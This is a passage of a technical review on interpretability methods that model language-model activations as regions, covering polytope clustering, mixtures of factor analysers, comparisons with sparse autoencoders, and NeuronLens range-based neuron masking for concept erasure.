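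They also amplified each direction while the model was generating text. This moved the text towards the described concept more effectively than SAE directions did, and more effectively than a supervised method that subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it. Each direction's score was its best over 14 combinations of strength and sign, so the results show how well a direction can work after tuning. Even so, these directions passed tests on new inputs and tests by intervention, neither of which Black and colleagues had run on their clusters.

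### How much a clean cluster proves

Black and colleagues expected small enough clusters to be monosemantic because neural networks are approximately smooth functions, which map nearby activations to similar outputs. They add that any clustering algorithm should work if it groups sufficiently close activations or codes.

The result is weak evidence for polytopes in particular, because if any smooth network has monosemantic regions once the regions are small enough, finding some doesn't show that polytope boundaries have anything to do with meaning. A region around a single activation is monosemantic by default. The 2022 experiments didn't measure how large and varied a region can become before it stops having a single meaning, which is the interesting question. They also didn't compare the clusters with clusters from an untrained network, although Black and colleagues did compare trained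 and untrained networks when they measured boundary density.

Some of the displayed clusters contain little variety. In the layer 0 cluster for "is", three of the five passages are the same piece of dialogue. In the cluster of forward slashes, two passages are nearly identical pages of software documentation. The Pile contains a lot of repetitive text, and because six tokens are taken from each sequence, several neighbours in a cluster can easily come from the same document. Other clusters are more convincing. The one for spans of time includes a political history, two pieces of fiction and an interview about rifle parts.

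In the discussion of the paper, one commenter distinguished two claims. The first, which the commenter found fairly intuitive, is that a network places inputs with similar meanings close together in the space of whole activation vectors. The second is that the values along a single polysemantic direction also form clusters, each with its own clear meaning, which would be surprising and much stronger evidence. Sharkey confirmed that they had clustered on the whole MLP layer, so their results bear on the first claim.

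Another weakness is that Black and colleagues give no figure more precise than "the majority". *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) measured the share of meaningful clusters in a different model, the early transformer language model BERT. The study clustered last-layer activations from about 210,000 tokens of news text, using an algorithm that puts every point into one of 1,000 clusters, with no noise category for difficult cases. Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters and judged 243, or 87%, to be meaningful.

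This suggests that a majority is plausible for GPT-2 as well, but the standard was generous. A cluster counted as meaningful if its words had any linguistic relationship, such as a shared suffix or capital letters. Dalvi and colleagues had also removed function words and every token that occurred more than ten times. People can often find a theme in a list of words after the fact, which is a problem for every method that relies on labels.

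Recent studies still use clustering, but often on something other than activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the pieces of text that activate a single neuron in Llama, converts them to embeddings (vectors that represent their content), and clusters these with HDBSCAN. For one neuron it finds three clusters, including one of irregular strings of letters. This shows that the neuron responds to different kinds of text, but not that these kinds lie in different regions of Llama's activation space.

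*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clusters 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities, which measure how parts of the small language model Pythia-14M respond to slight changes in the data. The clusters include words that start sentences and various kinds of mathematical and code-like text. Grouping tokens by the model's response to them reduces the need to infer that response from their positions in activation space.

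### Combinations of features

Clustering also has a problem that better measurements wouldn't solve. It assigns one label to the whole activation, but most inputs have several features at once. Clustering is the extreme case of a sparse dictionary. As Black and colleagues acknowledge, N clusters give N dictionary entries, and only one can be active at a time.

The number of clusters this requires grows very quickly. If a layer represents 1,000 features and three are present on each input, there are about 166 million possible combinations (1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6). A dictionary can describe them all with 1,000 directions, but clustering could need a separate region for each one. In any realistic dataset, most of these regions would contain too few examples to form a cluster.

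Black and colleagues reply that combinations may deserve regions of their own if each one interacts differently with the network's nonlinearities. In the cat-and-car network, each unit outputs 0.78 when both objects are present and 0.5 when only its own object is, so the effect of the pair isn't the sum of the separate effects. But Black and colleagues think such interactions almost certainly have a structure that researchers could learn. If so, listing the combinations one by one would miss that structure.

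Another commenter raised this problem with the example of adding whatever photos of sunny days have in common to a photo of a duck, to get a duck on a sunny day. If features are directions, one adds the "sunny" direction to the duck photo's activation. The method is much less clear if features are regions, since a duck on a sunny day and a car on a sunny day may lie in regions with no obvious connection. The commenter suggested that sunny photos might share the on/off states of some subset of neurons, in which case one could make the duck photo sunnier by setting those neurons to the same states.

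Sharkey replied that this was one of the major questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful for describing mechanisms. They had chosen clustering to capture the single meaning of a small region, but that meaning could itself be a combination of features, which clustering would not help to separate. A cluster for ducks on sunny days would therefore count as monosemantic. This makes the claim that most clusters are monosemantic easier to accept, but less useful to someone who wants to know which features are present.

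The BERT clusters show the same thing in practice. One consists of hyphenated adjectives, and another of superlatives ending in "-est". Dalvi and colleagues also found two neighbouring clusters of decimal numbers, one for percentages and one for amounts of money. The clusters don't separate the property these share, being decimals, from the one that distinguishes them. Dalvi and colleagues recovered some of this structure from the hierarchy in which their algorithm merges clusters. Annotators judged that 142 of 187 clusters (76%) still formed a meaningful group when merged with their nearest neighbour in the hierarchy. But a hierarchy can't represent every combination. If it divides photos first by subject and then by weather, the sunny photos are scattered across the subjects.

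Black and colleagues proposed decomposing the spline codes instead of clustering them. Their method would learn an overcomplete basis, which has more patterns than a code has digits, and describe each code as a combination of a few patterns. A pattern could cover several layers, so Sharkey described it as a direction in "pathway-space". But he expected the patterns to interact, so adding them would not always work.

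The cat-and-car network already has this difficulty. Its codes for a cat ear, (1,0,1), and a wheel, (0,1,1), add up to (1,1,2). But a neuron can't be on twice, so the actual code for both is (1,1,1). A method for decomposing codes would have to allow for neurons that several patterns share. *CSP-Atlas* also looks for on/off patterns, specific to concepts in Python code, but it starts from given concepts and does not learn a basis. In the AXRP interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey describes a later approach that breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations.

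Sparse autoencoders can represent many regions without describing each one separately. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) analyses autoencoders that keep only the K largest coefficients for each input. Each choice of K coefficients defines a region in which the autoencoder is a single affine map. With a dictionary of 1,000 directions and K = 3, up to 166 million regions share the same 1,000 directions. A sunny duck and a sunny car would be in different regions but could both use the "sunny" direction.

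This sharing reduces accuracy. Budd and colleagues prove that the most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder gives each region its own centre and its own few directions of variation. They illustrate this with 100 points from three clusters in a plane. An autoencoder reconstructed the points better than their cluster centres did, but worse than cluster centres with one local direction each. *From Directions to Regions*, by Shafran and colleagues, uses Gaussian regions that add this kind of variation within a cluster. But one region's directions have no built-in connection to another's, so the "sunny" direction among the ducks would have to be matched separately with the one among the cars.

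## Modelling activation space as many local Gaussian regions

HDBSCAN returns each cluster as a list of points, without describing how those points differ from one another, and it leaves activations that it labels as noise out of every cluster. A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) instead covers activation space with many Gaussian clouds, each with its own centre and its own few directions of variation, and can assign any activation to one of them. Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, presented MFA as a way to cluster data and reduce its dimension at the same time, and derived an exact algorithm for fitting it. Shafran and colleagues were, as far as they know, the first to apply it to language models.

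### A cloud with a few long axes

Factor analysis starts from the idea that a few hidden quantities, called factors, account for most of the ways in which measurements vary together. For an activation x in region k, the model is

x = μ_k + W_k z_k + ε

Here μ_k is the region's mean, or centroid. The vector z_k holds the values of R factors, which are independent standard normal variables under the model. The matrix W_k has one row per neuron and one column per factor. Its columns, called loadings, give the change in each neuron's activation when a factor rises by one. The last term, ε, is noise, independent across neurons, with variances on the diagonal of a matrix Ψ.

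Activations in the region then form a Gaussian cloud with covariance

C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

The first term stretches the cloud along at most R directions, and the second gives it some thickness along every axis.

Using only a few factors keeps the model to a manageable size. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two language models in the study, has 4,096 neurons in its residual stream, so an unrestricted covariance matrix would have about 8.4 million distinct entries per region. With ten factors, each region has 40,960 loadings, and all the regions share a single Ψ.

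The whole mixture adds up K of these clouds:

p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k)

N(x | μ_k, C_k) is the density of cloud k at x, and π_k is the expected share of activations from that cloud under the model.

### Which region an activation belongs to

Bayes' rule gives the probability that x came from region k, known as the region's responsibility for x:

R_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x | μ_j, C_j)

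Suppose there is only one neuron and two regions with equal weights. The first region has mean 0 and variance 1, and the second has mean 4 and variance 4. The point x = 2 is equally far from both means, but the density there is 0.054 for the first region and 0.121 for the second. Their responsibilities are therefore 0.31 and 0.69. The second region is more likely because a distance of 2 is only one of its standard deviations, but two of the first region's.

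K-means, a common clustering algorithm, cannot capture this because it assigns each point to the nearest centroid. It would treat x = 2 as a tie and assign x = 1.9 to the first region, although the second is still more probable there.

The two regions are equally probable at x = 1.66 and x = −4.33. Below −4.33 the second region is again more probable, because points that far out are extremely unlikely under the narrow first region. At x = −5 the second region's responsibility is 0.84, even though its mean is 9 away and the other mean is only 5 away. Both regions fit this point very poorly, with densities below 0.00001. Responsibilities always add up to one, so a point can be confidently assigned to a region that fits it very poorly.

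With many neurons the calculation is the same, but μ_k contains a typical value for each neuron. We can use the region to work out what a polysemantic neuron's value means, because the other neurons' values help determine which region the activation is in.

### A centroid plus a local offset

For each region, the model also estimates the factor values that best explain how x differs from the centroid:

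ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

The product W_k ẑ_k is the local offset, which describes where in the region the activation lies. The reconstruction of x adds up the regions' versions, weighted by responsibility:

x ≈ Σ_k R_k(x) (μ_k + W_k ẑ_k)

In this example, if the noise variance is 1 in both regions, the first region has no factor, and the second has one with a loading of √3, which brings its variance to 3 + 1 = 4. The point x = 2 is 2 below the second mean. The factor accounts for three quarters of this difference and noise for the rest, so the local offset is −1.5 and the second region reconstructs the point as 2.5. The first region reconstructs it as 0, so the weighted sum is 0.69 × 2.5, or about 1.73.

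Small differences in fit add up across thousands of neurons, so one region usually gets nearly all of the responsibility for an activation. In practice, the activation therefore splits into two vectors, the region's centroid and an offset from it. For example, an activation from a text about films might become the centroid of a region for genres plus an offset towards detective stories.

The offset has a definite value, but the individual loadings do not. If a region has two loadings a and b, replacing them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 leaves the covariance unchanged, because

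½(a + b)(a + b)ᵀ + ½(a − b)(a − b)ᵀ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ

The same holds for any rotation of the factors, since (W_k Q)(W_k Q)ᵀ = W_k W_kᵀ for every orthogonal matrix Q. If a followed genre and b followed medium (book or television, say), an equally good fit would have two loadings that each mix genre with medium. More data could not distinguish these fits, because the data determine only the subspace that the loadings span and how far the cloud extends within it.

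### Narrow and broad regions

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on the residual streams of two language models, using one layer about a third of the way through each model and another about two thirds through. These were layers 6 and 18 for Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 for Llama-3.1-8B. For each layer, they fitted mixtures of roughly 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten factors per region, to 100 million activations from the Pile.

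The starting centroids came from K-means on a sample of four million activations. The weights started equal, the loadings started random, and Ψ started as the identity matrix. Gradient descent then adjusted all of these together to minimise the average of −log p(x). With random centroids, training took 38,880 steps, compared with 28,008 from the K-means start, and often ended in a poor solution. Starting from randomly chosen activations was slightly faster than K-means but gave a worse fit.

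GPT-5-mini, a language model, classified a sample of regions by their content, using 25 well-fitting contexts from each. It labelled a region narrow if the contexts shared one token or a repeated phrase, and broad if they varied within a theme. On 29 regions, three human annotators agreed perfectly with one another and with the model. The annotators could also answer that there was no pattern, but they seldom did, and the published proportions exclude those cases.

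A narrow region can still contain several meanings. One region in Gemma collects uses of the word "developing". When Shafran and colleagues added the region's loadings to an activation one at a time, the first made the model more likely to continue with symptoms and diseases, the second with countries, and the third with terms from drug research. A region in Llama for the word "National" similarly divides into historic registers, sports leagues and political committees. In both cases, identifying how the word is used requires the local offset as well as the region.

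In Gemma, the proportion of narrow regions grows as the mixture gets larger, while in Llama most regions remain broad even with 32,000 of them. Shafran and colleagues conclude that activations cluster mainly by token in Gemma and by meaning in Llama, and suggest that differences in normalisation and attention may be the cause. They did not test this explanation, and two models are too few to establish it.

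Larger mixtures also had more loadings that separated contexts by content and fewer that separated them by form, such as capital letters or punctuation. The labels came from the 12 contexts at each end of a loading. This result is less secure because a loading is an arbitrary direction within its subspace, so another training run could produce different loadings. Human annotators also agreed only weakly on 58 of these loadings, with an average kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

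### Concepts that cover several regions

Separate regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings lie close together and as a group cover emotions. To measure how common such neighbourhoods are, Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the mixtures of 8,000 regions and found the three nearest centroids to each. A language model judged how many of these neighbours shared the region's theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%.

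That works out at 1.17 neighbours out of three, so most neighbouring regions were about something else. The paper gives no figure for randomly chosen pairs of regions, but it would presumably be much lower, since there are thousands of regions on varied subjects. The search also used plain distance between centroids, which ignores the shapes that MFA learns. A long, thin region may have close neighbours along its length whose centroids are far from its own.

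Some concepts need several regions because a single Gaussian has the wrong shape for them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that activations for the days of the week form a ring in Llama-3.1-8B, and that colours, ages and temperatures also lie on smooth curves or surfaces. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, their mean is at the centre and their variance along each axis is ½. A Gaussian with this mean and variance has its highest density at the centre, where there are no days, and is e ≈ 2.7 times as dense there as on the ring.

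*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes moving a language model's activations between weekdays while it answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Probability shifted steadily from one day to the next when the activations moved along the ring of weekdays. When they moved in a straight line through the ring's interior, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes an unrelated token became more probable than any day.

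Several small Gaussians placed around the ring avoid the empty centre. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) describes this as the purpose of MFA, which approximates a curved surface with flat local pieces. However, the pieces are not labelled as belonging together, so anyone who wants the whole concept has to reassemble it from neighbouring regions. The 61% figure suggests that this will sometimes fail.

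In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested how well one region can represent a whole concept. For each of six concepts, including animals, countries and days, they chose the best-matching MFA region, sampled points from it and moved activations towards those points. Their score, out of 2, rewards fluent text that follows the instruction, mentions the concept and covers many different instances of it. On Gemma-3-1B, MFA scored 1.40, against 0.99 for an SAE and 1.54 to 1.59 for methods that fit a single flat subspace directly to examples of the concept. That is a respectable result for MFA, which learned its regions from general text without any such examples.

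MFA was much less reliable on individual concepts. For days of the week, it scored 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.40 for the SAE, but it did better than the SAE in the other three models. Evidently, a region learned without labels does not have to match a concept a person has in mind.

Appapogu and colleagues also sampled points equally in all directions around the mean of a concept's examples, without using any learned directions. This scored 1.39 on Gemma-3-1B, practically the same as MFA, so the region's location seems to matter more than its shape on that model. The method did much worse on the other three models.

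### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Whether regions describe activations better than SAE directions depends partly on how concepts are arranged. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies which arrangements suit each kind of SAE. A feature in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a hyperplane, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest coefficients, works best when concepts differ in angle.

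They illustrated this with Gaussian clusters in a plane. For a cluster near the origin, which no straight line could separate from the rest, no ReLU SAE feature scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Their SpaDE design reached 1. SpaDE measures the squared distance from the activation to each of a set of learned prototypes and gives the nearest few positive weights that sum to 1. MFA responsibilities resemble these weights but also account for the shape of each region. Isolated clusters are the ideal case for any method based on distance.

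Shafran and colleagues compared the two approaches on real activations. They took 50 activations per method, broke each one into its parts, and judged whether each part was interpretable in context. For MFA the parts are the centroid and the local offset, and for the SAEs (public ones, with up to 131,000 features) they are all the active directions. The score is the interpretable share of the parts' total length:

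IF = Σ_interpretable ‖vᵢ‖ / Σ_all ‖vᵢ‖

MFA averaged 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29, but the parts had to pass different tests. An SAE feature counted as interpretable if its description in Neuronpedia, a public database, was relevant to the token. A language model judged relevance, and it agreed substantially with human annotators. An MFA centroid also had a description written in advance. For the offset, annotators instead compared the activation's ten nearest neighbours within the region with the ten farthest points. They accepted the offset if the activation and its neighbours shared a concept that was absent or much weaker in the distant points.

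The neighbour test is probably easier to pass. An annotator who sees the examples can accept any concept that fits them, while an SAE feature has to match a description written earlier from its strongest activations. The neighbour test also evaluates all ten factors together, because single loadings are arbitrary. In a comparable test for SAEs, an annotator would look at neighbouring contexts with similar sets of coefficients and identify what they have in common. Many SAE decompositions might well pass, but the study did not include such a test.

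The number of parts also affects the score. If a centroid is three times as long as the offset, an interpretable centroid guarantees a score of at least 0.75, even if annotators can't interpret the offset. An SAE splits the same activation into dozens of parts, and annotators can find each one uninterpretable independently of the others.

Bhalla and colleagues give another reason why SAE features score poorly when judged one at a time. In SAEs that they trained on Llama-3.1-8B, a curved concept was usually spread over many overlapping features. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the final digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. The year is easy to read from the group but not from any one feature. The researchers could recover such groups by analysing which features tend to occur together or exclude each other, but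 found the procedure unreliable. The spreading of concepts over several features partly accounts for the SAEs' low score. It also points to an advantage of MFA, whose few directions come already grouped.

The interpretable fraction also doesn't measure what a method fails to reconstruct. Shafran and colleagues measured reconstruction error separately, on ten million activations from Wikipedia. They write that the SAEs had the lower error in every setting, but in their figures MFA had the lower error in four of the twelve comparisons. Three of the four are at layer 8 of Llama, where the SAE's mean squared error was 0.023 and MFA's was at most 0.005. Replacing each activation with the nearest of 1,000 K-means centroids gave an error of 0.007 there. An SAE that does worse than this is probably badly matched to the data, so results from that layer are weak evidence about SAEs in general.

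MFA would probably still have some advantage in a fairer test, because two parts are easier to read than dozens, but the sizes of the two scores shouldn't be taken literally.

### One region at a time, or several parts at once

MFA assigns most activations to a single region, so, like clustering, it has trouble representing combinations such as ducks on sunny days. The local offset reduces this problem only within a region.

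*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) instead models an activation as a sum of points from several low-dimensional regions. Its method learns blocks of directions rather than single directions. Only a few blocks are active on each input, but the coefficients within an active block can vary freely. On artificial data made by adding points from known shapes, such as circles, spheres and rings, the block methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. MFA broke the shapes into fragments or flattened them.

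The artificial data exactly matched the block methods' assumption that activations are sums of blocks. The result therefore shows that MFA fails if this assumption holds, but not that it holds in real networks. There is some evidence that it does in DINOv3, an image model, where blocks described the activations more compactly than the single directions of SAEs did, and the concepts typically had two to four dimensions.

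In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for a rotation of the space that lets them divide its coordinates into groups, which form orthogonal subspaces. These subspaces are the same for every input, whereas each MFA region has its own subspace.

The method relies on the idea that a network can store mutually exclusive features in one small subspace with little interference. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under", so all the possible previous words can share a subspace. Information that varies independently, such as the topic, should go in a different one. With the right division, the activations within each subspace lie along a few lines and every point has a close neighbour, whereas a wrong division mixes unrelated information and spreads the points out. The method therefore adjusts the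 rotation to minimise the distance to the nearest neighbour within each subspace, and merges two subspaces when they still share too much information.

Huang and Hahn found that GPT-2 Small's activation for one occurrence of the word "a" encoded four things in four separate subspaces: the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the topic (licences and permission). MFA would summarise the same activation with one region and one offset.

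They checked the division by replacing the contents of one subspace at a time with contents from another prompt. If a subspace holds the previous word, for example, most of the effect of changing that word should come from that subspace. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when the effect is spread evenly and approaches one when a single subspace accounts for all of it. Their method averaged 0.71 over five tests based on known mechanisms in GPT-2, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by grouping SAE features and 0.21 for random ones. The method is limited to subspaces at exact right angles to each other, the search started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, and some of the smaller subspaces had no clear interpretation.

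*Invariant Atoms* (2026) uses one set of directions for all inputs but lets the directions' relative importance change with the context. In seven models, rescaling the shared directions for each input improved both reconstruction and the separation of meanings. Letting the directions rotate with the input ruined reconstruction. This is some evidence against giving each region its own directions, but the experiment used a network to predict new directions for each input, which is harder than fitting one fixed subspace to thousands of similar activations.

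### Fixed rank, and density as a guide to meaning

Using ten factors per region is a compromise to save computing time, since the true number of directions surely varies between regions. Hindupur and colleagues made five artificial clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions and found that a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. MFA has the same limitation, because it treats any variation in a region beyond ten directions as noise. The version in Ghahramani and Beal's *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers* can infer both the number of regions and the number of factors in each, but Shafran and colleagues used the same number of factors in every region for simplicity.

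Because MFA's noise covariance Ψ is diagonal, the model allows for extra variation along individual neurons but not along other directions. In the residual stream, rotating the axes would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so there is no particular reason for noise to follow them. Rotating the stream could therefore change how well MFA fits and perhaps which regions it finds.

The most important assumption is that dense parts of activation space are the meaningful ones. The model is trained to fit activations well on average, so common kinds of text get many regions and rare ones get few or none, regardless of their importance. An activation from a rare or unfamiliar kind of text is still assigned to some region, as x = −5 was in the example, but Shafran and colleagues warn that its reconstruction will be poor. Adding regions doesn't improve the reconstruction if the training text contained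 nothing similar.

MFA is fitted without using information about what later layers do with an activation, so a dense region might exist only because a word is frequent. The main evidence that MFA regions matter to the network's computation comes from interventions, in which MFA usually did better than SAEs at locating causal variables and at steering.

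## Assigning meanings to ranges of a single neuron's activation

An MFA region depends on thousands of neurons at once. A simpler approach is to divide a single neuron's activation values into ranges. If a neuron is moderately active on business news and strongly active on sports news, its value can show which of the two is present, even though the neuron is polysemantic.

Researchers usually describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it most, which leaves out its lower activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng) found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that lower activations often come from very different inputs. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) covered the full scale of activations in image models.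 It clustered each neuron's nonzero activations into ranges, then searched for the logical formula of concepts (such as "A or B, but not C") that best matched the image areas where the neuron's activation fell in each range. Some ranges were "unspecialized", with no particular concept.

### From labelled inputs to a range

NeuronLens, the method of Haider and colleagues, starts from the concepts instead. It gives each concept the range [μ − τσ, μ + τσ], where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's values on inputs labeled with that concept. They set τ to 2.5, which would cover 98.76% of the values if they were normally distributed. In the main experiments, NeuronLens sets the neuron to zero when its value falls in the range.

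A range of values for one neuron defines a slab of activation space. NeuronLens checks each neuron separately and zeroes those that are in range, so it might zero 300 neurons on one input and 200 on another. It doesn't require several neurons to be in range at once, which would narrow the region to the box where their slabs intersect.

A box that limits every neuron's range would be too small to be useful. GPT-2 Small has 768 neurons in its residual stream, and the main experiment uses half of them. If their values varied independently, only 0.9876³⁸⁴, or about 0.8%, of the concept's own activations would be in range on all 384. Real neurons are correlated, so the true share would be higher, but a box that excludes most of a concept's activations can't define the concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for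 SAEs. The region where a single SAE neuron is active can cover unrelated concepts, while a region that fixes the state of every neuron can be too small. The paper therefore represents each concept by the joint activity of a few neurons, whose number can vary by concept.

### Bell curves and how much they overlap

A range around the mean is a sensible summary only if the concept's values form a single hump. Haider and colleagues checked this with three statistics, averaged over the neurons of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Skewness, a measure of asymmetry, was within 0.01 of zero on all five datasets. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, was between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The largest gap between a neuron's cumulative distribution and a normal one was within their limit of 0.1 for between 91% and almost 100% of neurons.

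That tolerance is loose enough to pass an even mixture of two normal distributions with means four standard deviations apart, which has two separate peaks but a gap of only 0.099. However, the kurtosis of this mixture is only 1.7, so average kurtosis values above 3 suggest that few neurons have this shape.

The tests don't show that different concepts have different values. If a neuron had exactly the same distribution for business and sports news, both would pass. By layer 3 of GPT-2, 99% of neurons pass the test on news articles, but the curves for the different topics still overlap heavily and begin to separate only around layers 5 and 6. Even near the output, some neurons don't separate the topics. Neurons 480 and 675 are both among the top 5% for all four topics, but the curves are partly separate for 480 and coincide completely for 675.

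A range this wide includes many values from other classes even when the overlap is moderate. Suppose a neuron's values have a standard deviation of 1 for both business and sports news, with a mean of 3 for business and 5 for sports. The business range runs from 0.5 to 5.5. Its upper end is half a standard deviation above the sports mean, so the range includes 69% of the sports values. The means would have to be about 4.1 standard deviations apart for the range to include only 5% of them.

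Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited, but their pairwise figures support this only for some models. On DBPedia-14, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, 86% of class pairs overlapped by less than 25% in BERT, compared with 67% in GPT-2 and 27% in Llama. In Llama, only 4% of emotion pairs overlapped by less than 25%, and 42% overlapped by more than 75%.

These figures are based on AUROC, the probability that a random value from one concept is higher than a random value from another. AUROC can make concepts look better separated than their ranges are. In the example above, a random sports value exceeds a random business value 92% of the time, but the business range still captures most of the sports values.

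Haider and colleagues also read news articles from three points in one range of a neuron's activation. The neuron, number 1525 in Llama, responds mainly to science and technology news. Near the mean of the range, the articles are about computer chips from IBM, AMD and Arm. At the upper end, they lean towards business, with pricing plans for wireless internet and a telecoms company's share price. At the lower end, Haider and colleagues see themes from world and sports news, in articles about mice that became marathon runners and soldiers voting by e-mail.

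This is weak evidence for separate ranges. The third article at the lower end is about an IBM supercomputer, which is as technological as the chips. For neuron 2587, one of the articles at the "World / Sports" end is business news about Coach, the leather-goods company, joining a stock index. A language model identified the themes after being given the class labels and each article's place in the range, so it could easily have produced themes to fit that information.

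### Erasing one concept

In their main test, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one class at a time. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to name the class of a text. For Llama, they put a few labelled examples in the prompt and kept only texts that it classified correctly. For each class, they selected the neurons with the largest average absolute activations, 50% of the neurons in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. They then set these neurons to zero in the penultimate layer, at the token where the model predicts the class. They did this either always or only when a neuron's activation fell in the range for the class being erased.

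| Model | Dataset | Pairs overlapping by less than 25% | Target accuracy lost, always zeroed | Target accuracy lost, range only | Other classes' accuracy lost, always zeroed | Other classes' accuracy lost, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 67% | 0.810 | 0.782 | 0.154 | 0.015 |
| GPT-2 | AG-News (4 topics) | 23% | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.155 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions (6) | 22% | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.103 | 0.044 |
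| Llama-3.2-3B | DBPedia-14 | 27% | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.663 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AG-News | 18% | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.660 | 0.484 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | 4% | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.696 | 0.594 |

Damage to the target class is about the same with or without ranges, as expected when the range contains nearly all of that class's activations. The more important measure is damage to the other classes, which using ranges reduced in GPT-2 by 90% on DBPedia-14 and by a little under 60% on the other two datasets. In Llama, the reductions were only 27%, 27% and 15%. Even with ranges, Llama's accuracy on the other 13 DBPedia classes fell from 100% to about a third, so the effect was barely selective.

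Within each model, ranges helped least on the dataset with the most overlap. But overlap doesn't explain the difference between the models, since GPT-2 did much better on AG-News than Llama did on DBPedia-14 with a similar share of well-separated pairs. A likely reason is that GPT-2 was fine-tuned, because zeroing the neurons also did far less damage in GPT-2. In BERT, which was also fine-tuned, neither method reduced accuracy on the other classes.

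One of the four news topics was also an exception in GPT-2. Zeroing neurons only when their activations fell within the chosen ranges reduced accuracy on the other topics by 0.080, while zeroing them on every input reduced it by 0.024. The average probability of the correct answer on those topics fell by 0.510 with ranges and by 0.037 without them. Evidently, zeroing a different subset of neurons on each input can harm other topics more than zeroing them all.

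The choice of τ seems reasonable for GPT-2. In a separate test on AG-News, accuracy on the target topic fell from 0.90 at τ = 0.3 to 0.61 at τ = 2.4 and then levelled off. Accuracy on the other topics stayed near 0.93 up to τ = 2.7 and declined to 0.88 at τ = 4.5.

Results for Llama were better on finer distinctions, such as which pronoun or bracket comes next. Erasing "they" with ranges reduced accuracy on the other pronouns by 0.09, compared with 0.40 for full masking. Part of the improvement may come from a different choice of neurons. For these tests, Haider and colleagues selected the 20% of neurons whose mean activations differed most between concepts. The main experiment selected neurons by the size of their activations, which favours neurons with large activations on every input.

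### Ordinary text is mostly outside the ranges

Masking the selected neurons only within ranges of their activation did much less harm to Llama's general abilities than full masking, which always sets them to zero. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose from 7.0 to between 11.6 and 12.8 with full masking, but only to about 8 with range masking. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama normally scores 0.53. It scored 0.507 to 0.526 with full masking and 0.526 to 0.535 with range masking.

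This may not mean that each class has its own range. The ranges come from activations just before the model names a class, and ordinary Wikipedia sentences may produce different values. If so, the ranges would distinguish the classification task from other text better than they distinguish one class from another. A useful control would be to compute ranges from a random mix of classes and see whether perplexity stays just as low.

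Results from another model fit this explanation. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2025) applied both kinds of masking to Gemma-2-2B and measured selectivity as the target class's loss of accuracy minus that of the other classes. The two methods differed by less than 0.02 on four of five datasets, and masking ranges scored 0.04 higher on the fifth. But masking ranges raised perplexity by 0.7 to 2.3, while full masking raised it by 10.9 to 23.6.

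### Comparing concepts instead of covering one

A range depends only on the target concept's values, so it ignores other concepts that might have produced the same values. An alternative is to choose the concept that makes the observed value most likely. With one neuron and a normal distribution for each concept, this is the same calculation as an MFA responsibility, except that the concepts come from labels.

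In the business and sports example, the two concepts are equally likely at a value of 4. A rule that assigns everything below 4 to business captures 84% of the business values and 16% of the sports values. A range with τ = 1 also captures 16% of the sports values but only 68% of the business ones, because it leaves out the lowest values, which are the least likely to come from sports.

Fereidouni and colleagues used these probabilities to decide how strongly to reduce each activation in Gemma. On AG-News, selectivity was 0.347, compared with 0.081 for ranges, and perplexity rose by 0.4 instead of 1.0. Ranges were more selective on DBPedia-14, at 0.168 compared with 0.113.

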